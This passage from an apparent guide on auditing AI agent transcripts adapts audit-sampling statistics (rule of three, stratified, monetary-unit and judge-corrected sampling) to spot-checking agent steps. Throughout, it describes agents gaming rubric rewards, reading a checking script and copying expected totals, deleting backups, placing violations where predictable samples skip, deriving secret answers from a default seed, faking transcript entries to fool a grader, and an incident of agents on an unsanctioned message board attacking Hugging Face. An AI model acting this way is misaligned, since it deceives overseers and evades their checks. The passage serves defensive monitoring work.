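A flawed rubric does more harm in training than in evaluation. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so agents that at first exploit a loophole only rarely and by accident can learn to exploit it regularly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested partial credit on medical advice, using single answers rather than agent episodes. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as its reward. Its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long, and one advised calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

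The reward encouraged this. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding a mention of another item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it and avoided a specified failure. With this reward, the model scored 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores were higher than with the weighted sum but well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also varied by subject. In creative writing, judges that saw no rubric strongly preferred the model trained on the weighted sum.

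Agents may find other ways to exploit summed rewards. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a terminal, warns that rewarding each passed test can encourage ever longer runs.

Vetoes have the opposite problem in training. If every attempt at the migration breaks some mandatory rule, every attempt scores zero, and the agent can't learn which ones were better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this with outputs that had to satisfy two constraints. Rewarding only fully correct outputs could teach both constraints faster, as long as the model sometimes got everything right. But when one constraint started out much easier than the other, partial rewards could succeed where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

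In *INTERLOCK*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) trained two models only on their own episodes that met every mandatory criterion. The models' task pass rates on an outside benchmark of office workflows rose from 14.3% to 18.3% and from 9.0% to 13.5%. The researchers kept only tasks that each model had completed at least once in five attempts, so both models had full successes to learn from. They didn't train a comparison model on episodes with high partial scores, so the gains may not have come from the strict filter.

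## Random spot checks of an episode's steps

A veto for deleting the backup has no effect unless somebody notices the deletion. If the company has no copy of the original disk to compare with, the only evidence may be in the transcript. Reading all 400 steps takes a long time, so a reviewer may instead do a *spot check*, reading a sample of the steps and judging the episode by those.

Random spot checks usually catch bad behavior that an agent repeats, but they miss most bad acts that happen only once. Accountants worked out most of the theory behind this decades ago, because they can't check every invoice in a large company. Factories use similar arithmetic in acceptance sampling, testing a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch.

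### What auditors mean by a sample

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the Irish and British editions of an international standard, define audit sampling as checking fewer than all the items in a *population* to reach a conclusion about the whole. Every item must have a chance of selection. For one agent episode, the population is all of its steps.

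The *sampling unit* is the item that the auditor draws. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, gives the example of invoices with up to ten lines each. An auditor who draws invoices has to check every line on them, while one who draws lines checks only those. In grading an agent, the unit could be a single step, a window of consecutive steps or a whole episode.

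The *tolerable rate* is the highest rate of rule-breaking that the auditor will accept without changing plans. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audits of public companies, suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample. This rate can be reasonable because, as *AS 2315* notes, a payment without the required approval may still be correct. In a 400-step episode, 5% is 20 bad steps, which a company might accept if they were clumsy commands but not if they were deleted folders.

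*Sampling risk* is the risk that an auditor who checks a sample reaches a different conclusion than they would by checking everything. If the reviewer fails an episode whenever the sample contains a bad step, sampling can cause false acceptances but not false rejections. *Non-sampling risk* covers all other sources of error. For agents, the most important source is probably a reviewer who reads a bad step and doesn't recognise it.

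A sample supports conclusions only about the items the auditor could have drawn. In another example from the AICPA, an auditor wants to test all the payment vouchers from one year and draws a sample from a filing cabinet. If someone has removed vouchers from the cabinet, the auditor's conclusion doesn't cover them. Likewise, if the logging software never recorded the deletion at step 260, no sample from the transcript will include it.

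Sometimes the reviewer draws a step whose record is missing or unreadable. IAASA requires auditors to count such an item as a failure unless they can check it another way. That seems a sensible default for agents too, especially those that might be able to edit their own logs.

### The chance of drawing a bad step

Suppose an episode has N steps, D of them are bad, and the reviewer reads n steps chosen at random. There are C(N, n) different sets of n steps, and C(N − D, n) of those sets contain no bad step. Every set is equally likely, so

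chance of drawing at least one bad step = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

If only one step is bad, this simplifies to n/N, so a reviewer who reads 40 of 400 steps has a 10% chance of drawing it. Every step has the same chance of ending up in the sample, which is called its *inclusion probability*.

Suppose the instructions for the database migration told the agent not to open the checking script, so that steps 130 and 260 are both recognisably bad. The reviewer misses both if step 130 is one of the 360 unread steps out of 400 and step 260 is one of the other 359 unread steps out of the remaining 399. The chance of that is 360/400 × 359/399, or 81%, so the reviewer sees at least one of them 19% of the time.

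| Bad steps among 400 | Chance of drawing at least one in 40 | Steps to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 380 |
| 2 | 19% | 311 |
| 5 | 41% | 180 |
| 20 | 88% | 55 |

Random spot checks easily find frequent faults. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises, most of them between 100 and 800 messages long. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals. Reading one random model message from any of these transcripts would almost certainly reveal the problem, and a random sample of ten of that model's transcripts would include at least one of these transcripts 97% of the time.

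Auditors can use samples of about the same size for small and large companies. In one of AICPA's tables, the required sample grows only from 87 items to 93 as the population grows from 500 to 100,000. This works because the auditor wants to detect a given rate of errors, and at that rate a larger population contains more errors. But if an agent deletes something only once, a sample of fixed size is less likely to include that step in a longer episode. Forty random steps have a 10% chance of including it if the episode has 400 steps, but only a 1% chance if it has 4,000.

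### When every step in the sample is clean

If the reviewer reads 40 random steps and finds nothing wrong, how many bad steps could the episode still contain? Let p be the share of steps that are bad. When the sample is small compared with the episode, the chance that all n steps in it are clean is about (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

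(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations that reported no deaths or lost limbs from blood vessel injuries. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

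Auditors' sample sizes follow the same rule, which gives 3/0.05, or 60 items, for a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The AICPA's tables give 59 items for a 5% rate and 149 for a 2% rate.

For 40 clean steps, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%, which would be 30 steps in a 400-step episode. The exact formula gives 27, so a reviewer who reads 40 steps and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the agent took no more than 27 bad steps.

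Even a much lower limit on the rate of bad steps would reveal little about a single catastrophic step. One deletion in 400 steps is a rate of 0.25%, and the rule of three requires 1,200 clean steps to reach that limit, three times as many as the episode has. The exact formula requires fewer because the episode is finite, but it still requires 380. A rate also counts all bad steps equally, so four misspelt file names give the same rate as four deleted folders.

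The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one where an error could be large enough to distort the accounts by itself. For someone grading an agent, the equivalent would be to read every deletion, which is a reason to sample some kinds of step more heavily than others.

Averaging the upper limits from several episodes gives too high a limit for the group. Suppose a company runs the agent on ten migrations of equal length and reads 40 random steps from each, all clean. Each sample has an upper limit of 7.5%, so the average of the ten limits is also 7.5%. But the company has read 400 clean steps in total, so the limit for the ten migrations together is about 0.75%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three partly because combining several of these limits compounds their overestimates of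 risk. The pooled limit applies to the average over the ten migrations, and any one of them could still contain a deleted backup.

The same arithmetic applies to sampling whole transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's team began by reading a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks, and later noted that a better protocol could include a sampling procedure that puts a statistical limit on how common a feature is. If a team read 60 random transcripts out of the 6,390 and none had a particular fault, about 300 of the others could still have it.

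### Reviewers who misjudge what they read

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every bad step in the sample. The AICPA warns that no sampling method can measure the risk that an auditor looks at an error and doesn't recognise it.

If the reviewer recognises 80% of bad steps, the chance of catching at least one of the two bad acts in the migration falls from 19% to about 15%. When an episode has only one bad step, the same reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it even after reading the whole transcript.

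False alarms may be the bigger problem. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of good steps, 33% of flawless episodes will have at least one flagged step in a sample of 40. A spot check would then be more likely to flag a flawless migration than to catch the real faults in the bad one. A second reviewer can correct most of these false alarms with little work, since few steps are flagged, but won't catch the bad steps that the first reviewer missed.

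### Single steps or windows

Some faults don't show in any single step. Opening the checking script at step 130 may be innocent, because an agent might do this only to check what format the script requires. If the agent then copies the totals into the reconciliation file at step 134, that step looks innocent too, because writing totals there is part of the task. A reviewer has to read both steps to see where the figures came from. The chance that a random sample of 40 steps includes both is 40/400 × 39/399, or about 1%. If the copying can be detected only by reading both steps, the chance of finding either the copying or the deletion drops from 19% to 11%.

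The reviewer could instead read windows of consecutive steps, so that related steps are more likely to appear together. For example, they could divide the episode into 40 windows of ten steps and read four chosen at random. The windows should begin at a random point, with any steps left over at the two ends forming one window. Otherwise the same pairs of steps would always fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

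| Fault | 40 single steps | Four windows of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One bad step | 10% | 10% |
| Five bad steps, far apart | 41% | 43% |
| Five bad steps in a row | 41% | 14% |
| Two steps, four apart, that show the fault only together | 1% | 6% |
| Two steps, far apart, that show the fault only together | 1% | 1% |

Windows are six times as likely to reveal the copying, but the chance is still only 6%. They are much less likely to catch five bad steps in a row, because all five usually fall in the same window, which the reviewer probably won't read. Eight windows of five steps would be a compromise, with a 17% chance of catching the five in a row and a 3% chance of revealing the copying.

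Auditors are wary of windows for a similar reason. IAASA notes that neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere, so a block of them is rarely a good basis for conclusions about the whole population. In an AICPA example, an auditor who checks every voucher from three days of the year has sampled only 3 units out of 250 business days, even if those days contain many vouchers.

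Consecutive agent steps often share the same error. An agent that misreads a column heading will probably work from that misreading for many steps, so a reviewer who reads ten of them in a row learns little more than from reading one. Sampling single steps at random avoids this problem because the formula depends on how many steps are bad, not on where they are.

A clean result from windows is also weaker evidence. After four clean windows, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that at most 20 of the 40 windows contain a fault.

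However, windows give the reviewer context, which may help them recognise a bad step. Deleting a folder looks harmless if the reviewer can't tell what was in it. Suppose a reviewer recognises a bad step half the time when it is shown alone, and 90% of the time when it is shown in a window. The chance of catching one bad deletion is then 5% with single steps and 9% with windows. For five bad steps in a row, single steps are still better, with a chance of about 23% compared with at most 14% for windows.

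A company that wants to know how an agent usually behaves could also sample whole episodes. Suppose it has time to read 2,400 steps, each episode has 400 steps, and one episode in ten contains a deletion. Reading six full transcripts gives a 47% chance of finding at least one deletion, while reading 40 random steps from each of 60 episodes gives a 45% chance. If a reviewer must read two particular steps to notice the fault, the chances are 47% and 6%. Reading a few complete transcripts is therefore often a better way to learn about the agent, although it leaves the other 54 episodes ungraded.

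### Keeping the choice unpredictable

The formulas also assume that the agent's bad steps are independent of the reviewer's choice of steps. If the reviewer always reads every tenth step, an agent with this information can open the checking script at step 131 without any risk of being caught.

Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. In a simple version, the agent breaks a rule at one step of its choice, and the reviewer reads 40 of the 400 steps. The reviewer wins if those 40 include the step where the agent broke the rule, and otherwise the agent wins. If every step is equally likely to be in the sample, the reviewer has a 10% chance of winning, whichever step the agent chooses.

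No other way of choosing 40 steps can guarantee more than that. The reviewer always reads 40 steps, so the steps' inclusion probabilities must add up to 40 and average 10%. If some steps have a higher probability, others must have a lower one, and an agent that knows the probabilities can break the rule there. Equal probabilities are therefore the safest choice if a violation does the same harm at any step, but not if some steps can do more harm than others.

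This guarantee holds even if the agent knows the method, but not if it knows which steps the reviewer will read, so the reviewer should draw the sample after the episode ends. If a list of chosen steps exists while the agent is working, the agent might find it, as the migration agent found the expected totals.

The random number generator needs protection too. It usually starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce the draw. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked out their secret answers from a default seed and public task details. Random sampling is also little help if the agent can rewrite the sampled steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that agents faked some entries in their own transcripts while looking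 for ways to fool a grader they wrongly believed would read them.

People are poor at choosing randomly. IAASA allows auditors to pick items without a fixed method, but warns them against avoiding items that are hard to find and against always choosing or always skipping the first and last entries on a page. A reviewer scrolling through a transcript might well skip the longest outputs.

Sampling at fixed intervals can also go wrong by accident. AICPA gives the example of a construction company's payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers. An auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none of them. An agent that saves its work every ten steps would create the same problem.

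Training can also accidentally teach an agent to exploit predictable checks, because episodes get more reward when all their violations fall in steps the grader doesn't read.

Even a random check may be too weak to discourage shortcuts. Suppose honest work passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut always gives an acceptable result but involves one recognisably bad step. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If the reviewer checks 40 of 400 steps, the shortcut earns 0.9 on average and honest work earns 0.6. For honest work to earn more, the reviewer would have to check more than 160 steps or give a detected shortcut a reward below −3. A penalty that large would also make every false alarm on an honest episode much more harmful.

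### Tracing 100 messages to the agents that wrote them

Random samples are much more useful for estimating proportions, as Wijk and colleagues found when they investigated the July 2026 incident. Many of the OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had a copy of the message board and a collection of agent transcripts, and they needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered.

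They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out shared files, and had an AI system search the about 285 transcripts they had at that stage for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 sampled messages about the attack, the search traced only three to the agents that wrote them.

OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found who wrote six of the 15 messages, so the first search had missed half of those it could have found. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this reviewer error. The sample was also too small to show that the transcripts covered less than half of the activity, because six out of 15 could occur by chance even if they covered somewhat more than half. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the transcripts. This showed that the transcripts covered less than half of the activity, and OpenAI gave the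 investigators a much larger set.

With about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or was missing a part that was lost when the agent's working environment was reset. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

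The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. If 4.7% of messages came from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one such message about 5% of the time. The sample therefore supports "over 95%", with 99% as the best estimate. For the second claim, 93 out of 100 means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity is consistent with that range.

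The check worked because the investigators drew the sample from the message board. Random steps from the transcripts couldn't have revealed that other transcripts were missing. Similarly, the PCAOB says an auditor has to look for unrecorded sales in the shipping documents, because they won't be in the sales records.

Because the sample consisted of messages, an agent that posted 500 was far more likely to appear in it than one that posted five, and an agent that only read the board couldn't appear at all. Finding the authors of 99% of messages therefore doesn't mean that the collection included 99% of the agents. The agents also communicated through other channels, although the investigators thought these carried only a small minority of the communication.

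A company could test its own transcripts in a similar way. If the database server keeps a separate log of changes that the agent can't edit, a reviewer could draw 60 random changes from it and look in the transcript for the step that made each one. If every change had a matching step, the company could be 95% confident that the transcript covered at least 95% of the logged changes, though any missing changes could still include the deletion of the backup folder.

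## Checking risky steps more often

An equal-chance sample is as likely to include a step that lists a folder's contents as one that deletes the folder. A reviewer can find damage with much less work by sorting the steps by type and reading more of the dangerous types. This method can be worse at finding shortcuts, because they often consist of steps that look harmless, so the reviewer should still read some of those steps.

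### Sorting the steps into strata

*Stratified sampling* means dividing a population into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 40 of the migration's 400 steps change something, for example by writing a table or deleting a folder, and the other 360 only read or compute. The reviewer reads all 40 changes and a random 5% of the rest (18 steps), for a total of 58 checks.

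| What the sample has to include | 58 steps at equal chance | 40 changes and 18 others |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion (step 260) | 14.5% | 100% |
| The opening of the checking script (step 130) | 14.5% | 5% |
| Both the opening and the copying (steps 130 and 134) | 2% | 5% |

The stratified sample always includes the deletion. But opening the script was just a read, so the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing that step, about a third of the chance that 58 uniform checks would give.

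If the reviewer has to see both steps to recognise the copied totals, stratified sampling does better, because step 134, where the agent wrote the totals, was a change and is always in the sample. The reviewer could also read the five steps before every change to see where the written data came from. This would add at most 200 checks and would always include step 130.

Reads also matter in *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent will read. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic episodes with all 71,024 steps labeled. The ten tools that most often delivered the hidden instructions only read data, while the ten that agents most often used to carry them out all change something. A reviewer who read only the changes would see the damage but not where the instructions came from.

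A grader can sort many steps by risk using the names of the tools they call. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that decide for themselves when to help, and gives them 48 commands. Of these, 29 only retrieve information. The other 19 fall into three levels, with reminders and flags at the bottom, drafts in the middle, and payments, sent messages and calendar changes at the top.

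General-purpose tools are harder to sort because a shell command might list a folder or delete it. Liu and colleagues counted 43,750 steps by type in OpenClawBench, the collection of tool-use episodes. About 13% were writes or messages, and another 7% ran code or shell commands. It seems safest to treat a code or shell step as a change unless its text clearly shows otherwise. An edit to a test looks like any other file write, so the reviewer has to sort by file as well as by tool.

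### How many steps to read from each stratum

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so that the resulting estimate is as precise as possible. With n checks in total, stratum h gets

n_h = n × N_h × S_h / (sum of N_k × S_k over all strata),

where N_h is the number of steps in the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of whatever the reviewer is estimating. If a share p of the steps is bad and the reviewer only counts bad steps, S is √(p(1 − p)).

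Suppose past migrations suggest that 10% of changes and 1% of other steps are bad. The standard deviations are then 0.30 and 0.10, and N × S is 12 for the changes and about 36 for the other steps. About 15 of the 58 checks therefore go to changes and 43 to other steps. Over many such episodes, this design needs about 23% fewer checks than uniform sampling for the same precision.

It also leaves 25 of the 40 changes unread, because it counts all bad steps equally. A company that cares about harm should estimate the total harm instead of the number of bad steps. If a bad change does 20 times as much harm as a bad read, N × S for the changes rises to 240 and the formula gives them about 50 checks. There are only 40 changes, so the reviewer reads them all and uses the other 18 checks on the remaining steps, which is the design in the table. The design is the same whenever a bad change is at least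 about seven times as harmful as a bad read.

Poor estimates lead to a poor allocation. For example, if a type of step has never shown a fault, its estimated S is 0 and it gets no checks, so reviewers need to set a minimum number of checks for every stratum. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that runs around models, sets a similar minimum when choosing which runs to annotate. Within each band of scores, every type of task gets at least two runs if that many exist.

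### Sampling in proportion to possible loss

Auditors often go further and sample individual dollars instead of invoices, a method called *monetary-unit sampling*. This makes a $10,000 invoice ten times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. To apply this to an agent, a company first has to estimate how much each step could cost it.

| Type of step | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The cost of recreating the data, which is small if a working copy exists |
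| Payment | The amount, less what the company could recover |
| Message sent | The cost of a false promise or a leaked secret, usually higher for outside recipients |
| Permission change | The value of everything the permission exposes while it lasts |
| Edit to a test | The cost of accepting bad work that the original test would have caught |

The reviewer then lines up the possible losses end to end, picks a random starting point, and reads the step at every $5,000 mark from there. A step with a possible loss of x dollars has an inclusion probability of x/5,000, or 1 if x is larger than 5,000.

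Suppose deleting the backup could cost $50,000, four permission changes $6,000 each, the 35 other changes $640 each, and the remaining 360 steps $10 each, for a total of $100,000. The reviewer will certainly read the deletion and the four permission changes, and has a 12.8% chance of reading each of the other changes and a 0.2% chance of reading each remaining step. The reviewer therefore finds the deletion by reading about ten steps on average, far fewer than 58, but will almost never find step 130.

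Auditors know that this method is unlikely to sample an item whose recorded value is far too low. Here, opening the checking script counts for only $10, even though it made the reconciliation worthless. The company could give access to the checking script the same value as an edit to a test, but only if it thought of that in advance.

### Weighting what the reviewer finds

When some steps are more likely to be in the sample than others, simply counting the faults gives a misleading total. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* corrects this by dividing each finding by its inclusion probability:

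estimated total = sum of y_i / π_i over the steps in the sample,

where y_i is 1 if step i is bad and 0 if it isn't, and π_i is the step's inclusion probability. A bad step with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20, because on average 19 others like it go unread.

Suppose the company reviews 100 migrations, reading all 4,000 changes and 1,800 of the 36,000 other steps. It finds 120 bad changes and 9 other bad steps. The estimate is 120/1 + 9/0.05, or 300 bad steps, which is 0.75% of all 40,000 steps. Its standard error is about 58 bad steps, all of it from the 9 findings that count as 20 each. Without weights, the 129 bad steps found among the 5,800 read would suggest a rate of 2.2%, or about 890 bad steps.

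The estimator is nearly useless for a single episode. If steps 130 and 260 are the only bad ones, the reviewer will report 1 bad step 95% of the time and 21 the other 5%. The reviewer never reports the correct count of 2, although the reports average to it.

Weighting can't correct for steps whose inclusion probability is zero. A reviewer who reads only the changes, however many, will never see an agent open the checking script, even if it does so in every one of 1,000 migrations.

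Missing files can cause this. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraceBench, which tests agents that operate phone apps. AI systems labelled the agents' steps, and human experts audited a sample of the labels against video. The audit excluded 676 of the 3,718 episodes because the researchers had no video files for them. All 676 came from two models, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. According to the unaudited labels, UI-TARS strayed from the expected path in about half of its steps, the highest rate of the eleven models. The audit provides no direct evidence on whether that figure is right.

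### How four agent datasets chose cases for people to read

| Source | What people read | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain | 1,200 of 12,536 episodes | 200 from each of six categories |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 steps, 300 episodes and another 140 episodes | Steps from all 13 types; 50 episodes per model; then extra cases of rare faults |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,487 of 34,767 steps, from 313 episodes | At least one episode for each combination of model, instruction style and scenario |
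| Pei and colleagues | 8,000 responses by ten models | Two decision points per model and scenario, with balanced positions |

The audit of AgentDrift's labels sampled 200 episodes from every category. This gives similar precision for each category's error rate, but an episode's chance of being sampled ranges from 5% for the 4,000 ordinary harmless episodes to 22% for the 900 in which the agent carries out the attack after a delay. The audit found 99.6% of the sample correctly labelled, which implies five mislabelled episodes. Each represents 20 episodes in the dataset if it was an ordinary harmless one, and 4.5 if it was a delayed attack. The error rate for the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8%, depending on which categories the five errors were in. The labels look very good either way, but with more errors it would matter how many episodes each one represents.

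Liu and colleagues' experience shows why rare faults need their own sample. Only 25 of their 300 episodes were faulty, and two of the five fault types didn't appear. They therefore added 140 episodes chosen mostly by fault type, including 20 for each missing type. They point out that such balanced samples can't show how common faults are. Their check of step-type labels also covered every type, but it included only one of 39 messages and one of 238 writes to memory or state. Both labels were right, which is weak evidence about the other messages and writes.

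The audit of GraceBench covered 10% of the eligible steps, and the AI labels agreed fairly well with the experts', with kappas from 0.77 to 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues drew whole episodes and read every step in them. Like sampling windows of consecutive steps, this probably gives less precision than drawing the same number of steps separately. The reviewers did not know which model's steps they were reading or what label the AI had given, which is a good safeguard against copying the AI's mistakes.

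In HALO, each scenario has four to six events, and the assistant must decide after each one whether to act. People then judged the responses themselves. Pei and colleagues chose the decision points without looking at any verdicts, and the number of responses they took from each position in a scenario differed by at most one. Otherwise a model might have looked better only because more of its responses came from easy moments. When they adjusted for which points each model got, no score moved by more than 1.69 percentage points and the ranking stayed the same. A reviewer of long episodes could also balance positions, by drawing equally from the first, second, third and last hundred steps.

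### Correcting a judge's labels with a small human sample

A language-model judge can label every step cheaply, but its total will be wrong if it flags too many steps or too few. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects the total using a random sample that people have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

estimate = p̂ − (1/m) × sum of (Ŷ_j − Y_j),

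where p̂ is the share of steps that the judge flags and m is the size of the human sample. For each step j in that sample, Ŷ_j is 1 if the judge flags it and Y_j is 1 if the person does. The formula subtracts the judge's average excess over the person.

Suppose the judge flags 2.6% of 39,000 steps, and people label another 1,000. People find 20 bad steps in those 1,000. The judge flags 26, because it misses 4 of the 20 bad steps and wrongly flags 10 good ones. It therefore overcounts by 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, so the corrected estimate of the share of bad steps is 2.6% − 0.6% = 2.0%.

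The human sample gives 2.0% by itself, so the judge can only add precision. The variance of the corrected estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − (θ − p)²)/m,

where p is the judge's expected flag rate, n is the number of steps that only the judge labels, d is the share on which judge and person disagree, and θ is the true share of bad steps. People alone would have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. In the example the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.38 percentage points. People working alone would need about 1,340 labels to match that, so the judge saves about 340.

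The judge's labels stop making the estimate more precise once the judge disagrees with people about as often as bad steps occur. When bad steps are rare, the judge must therefore be very accurate to help. If this judge wrongly flagged 5% of good steps instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would have more than 2.5 times the variance of an estimate from the human sample alone. A simple remedy is to multiply all the judge's labels by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance, so that a poor judge has little influence.

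In a later round of labelling than the one behind Liu and colleagues' 9.3% figure, people read 300 test episodes and found 25 faulty, while a language model flagged 45 of the same 300. The model flagged 14.7% of the other 2,346 test episodes. The corrected rate is 8.1%, against 8.3% from the human sample alone, and by the formula above the standard error is about 1.6 points for both. The model's labels don't make the estimate more precise in this simple version. With a factor of about 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points.

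AgentDrift would be a much worse case. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check all their episodes, and it rejected about 60% of them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless episodes designed to look suspicious, such as one where a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own audit address. The human audit suggests that almost none of these rejections concerned real labelling errors. Using 1,200 random human labels to correct the model's estimate of the error rate would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the human labels alone.

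*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for such corrections and includes a case study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled agent episodes. People must still review a random sample of steps, because they won't learn what the judge missed if they read only the steps it flagged.

### Triage signals compared with random selection

A *triage signal* is anything that suggests where to look first, such as an error message or a disagreement between two models. Direct comparisons of triage signals with random selection seem to be rare for agent steps, and one of the clearest comes from a related task, extracting data from clinical trial reports. In *EviSearch* (2026), AI agents extract the data into a table, and people review the cells where the agents disagree. These made up 15.6% of the cells and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised the table's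 accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of random cells raised it to only 93.0%.

The other 60% of the errors were in cells that this signal did not flag. When people also reviewed the cells that both agents had left empty, accuracy reached 98.0%, but they had to read 63.4% of the table.

In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) score each step of a customer service conversation by the largest of four signals: how improbable the wording was, how much the agent repeated itself, how poorly a tool's result matched the request, and how poorly the user's reply matched the agent's message. They take the maximum because they believe a few critical moments cause most failures, and an average would hide those moments. The combined score predicted failed tasks better than earlier measures of uncertainty, but this doesn't show that reading the highest-scoring steps finds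 more faults than reading random ones. The signals also mostly detect confusion, so they may miss an agent that calmly opens the checking script or deletes a backup.

*Hodoscope* (2026) looks for actions that are much more common in one group of episodes, such as those from one model, than in others. It places similar actions near each other on a map, then suggests an order for reading them. The order favors actions that are unusually common in the group and far on the map from those already chosen, so reviewers don't keep reading near-identical examples. In one test, the map highlighted a cluster of actions in which a model exploited a project's version history. This method should work well for repeated behavior, but it is unlikely to highlight something an agent does only once, such as deleting a backup.

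Liu and colleagues' risk score is closer to the strata described above. It adds points for each risky event, such as 2.2 for writing a file and 1.6 for an error, and more for writing while uncertain. It ranks a random faulty episode above a random sound one about 76% of the time. Setting all the main weights to 1 lowers this only to 72%, so a company doesn't need to get the weights exactly right.

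The 6% of passing episodes with the highest risk scores contained 61% of all passing episodes labelled faulty, compared with about 6% expected in a random sample of the same size. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the model that assigned the labels had access to the risk category. Of the 29,231 passing episodes with lower scores, 1,139 were also labelled faulty. A reviewer who read 300 of these lower-scoring episodes at random would expect to find about 12 faulty ones, enough to see that the risk score was missing a substantial number of faults.

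## Letting a judge select the relevant steps

A risk score identifies the steps that look dangerous. Most automated judges of web and desktop agents instead select the steps most relevant to deciding whether the agent did the task. A busy person would probably read a transcript similarly.

Selecting steps by relevance gives no statistical guarantee, because each step's chance of being selected is unknown and may be zero for a step that looks irrelevant. If a judge reads the 40 most relevant steps of the migration and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three doesn't apply, and the other 360 steps could contain any number of deletions.

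### How judges choose what to read

Some judges rely mainly on the end of an episode. Autonomous Evaluation, an early judge for web agents, uses the last screenshot. The judge for the web-task benchmark WebVoyager gets every screenshot, or only the last 30 if there are too many. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) gives its judge the first and last screenshots and a text version of the last page. An error in the middle of a long episode may not show in any of these inputs.

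*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, which selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole episode. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant, then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. WebJudge bases its verdict on the key points, the full list of actions and the screenshots that scored at least 3, up to a maximum that *FocusMem* (2026) gives as fifty. It doesn't read the agent's final answer, because agents often make things up there.

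When all three judges ran on o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of episodes, compared with 79.5% for Autonomous Evaluation and 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Agreement fell sharply for the other two as episodes grew longer, but stayed fairly steady for WebJudge up to 80 steps.

A judge with tools can choose which steps to inspect as it grades. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that run explicit checks and use the results to decide what to inspect next and when to stop. The judge in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads a short text timeline of the episode, then opens one screenshot at a time to answer a specific question, for at most eight rounds.

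### The relevance matrix step by step

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier selects the screenshots for each rubric criterion as follows:

1. One model call looks at one screenshot and scores its relevance to every criterion, apparently from 0 to 10. The calls for different screenshots can run at the same time.
2. The scores form a matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
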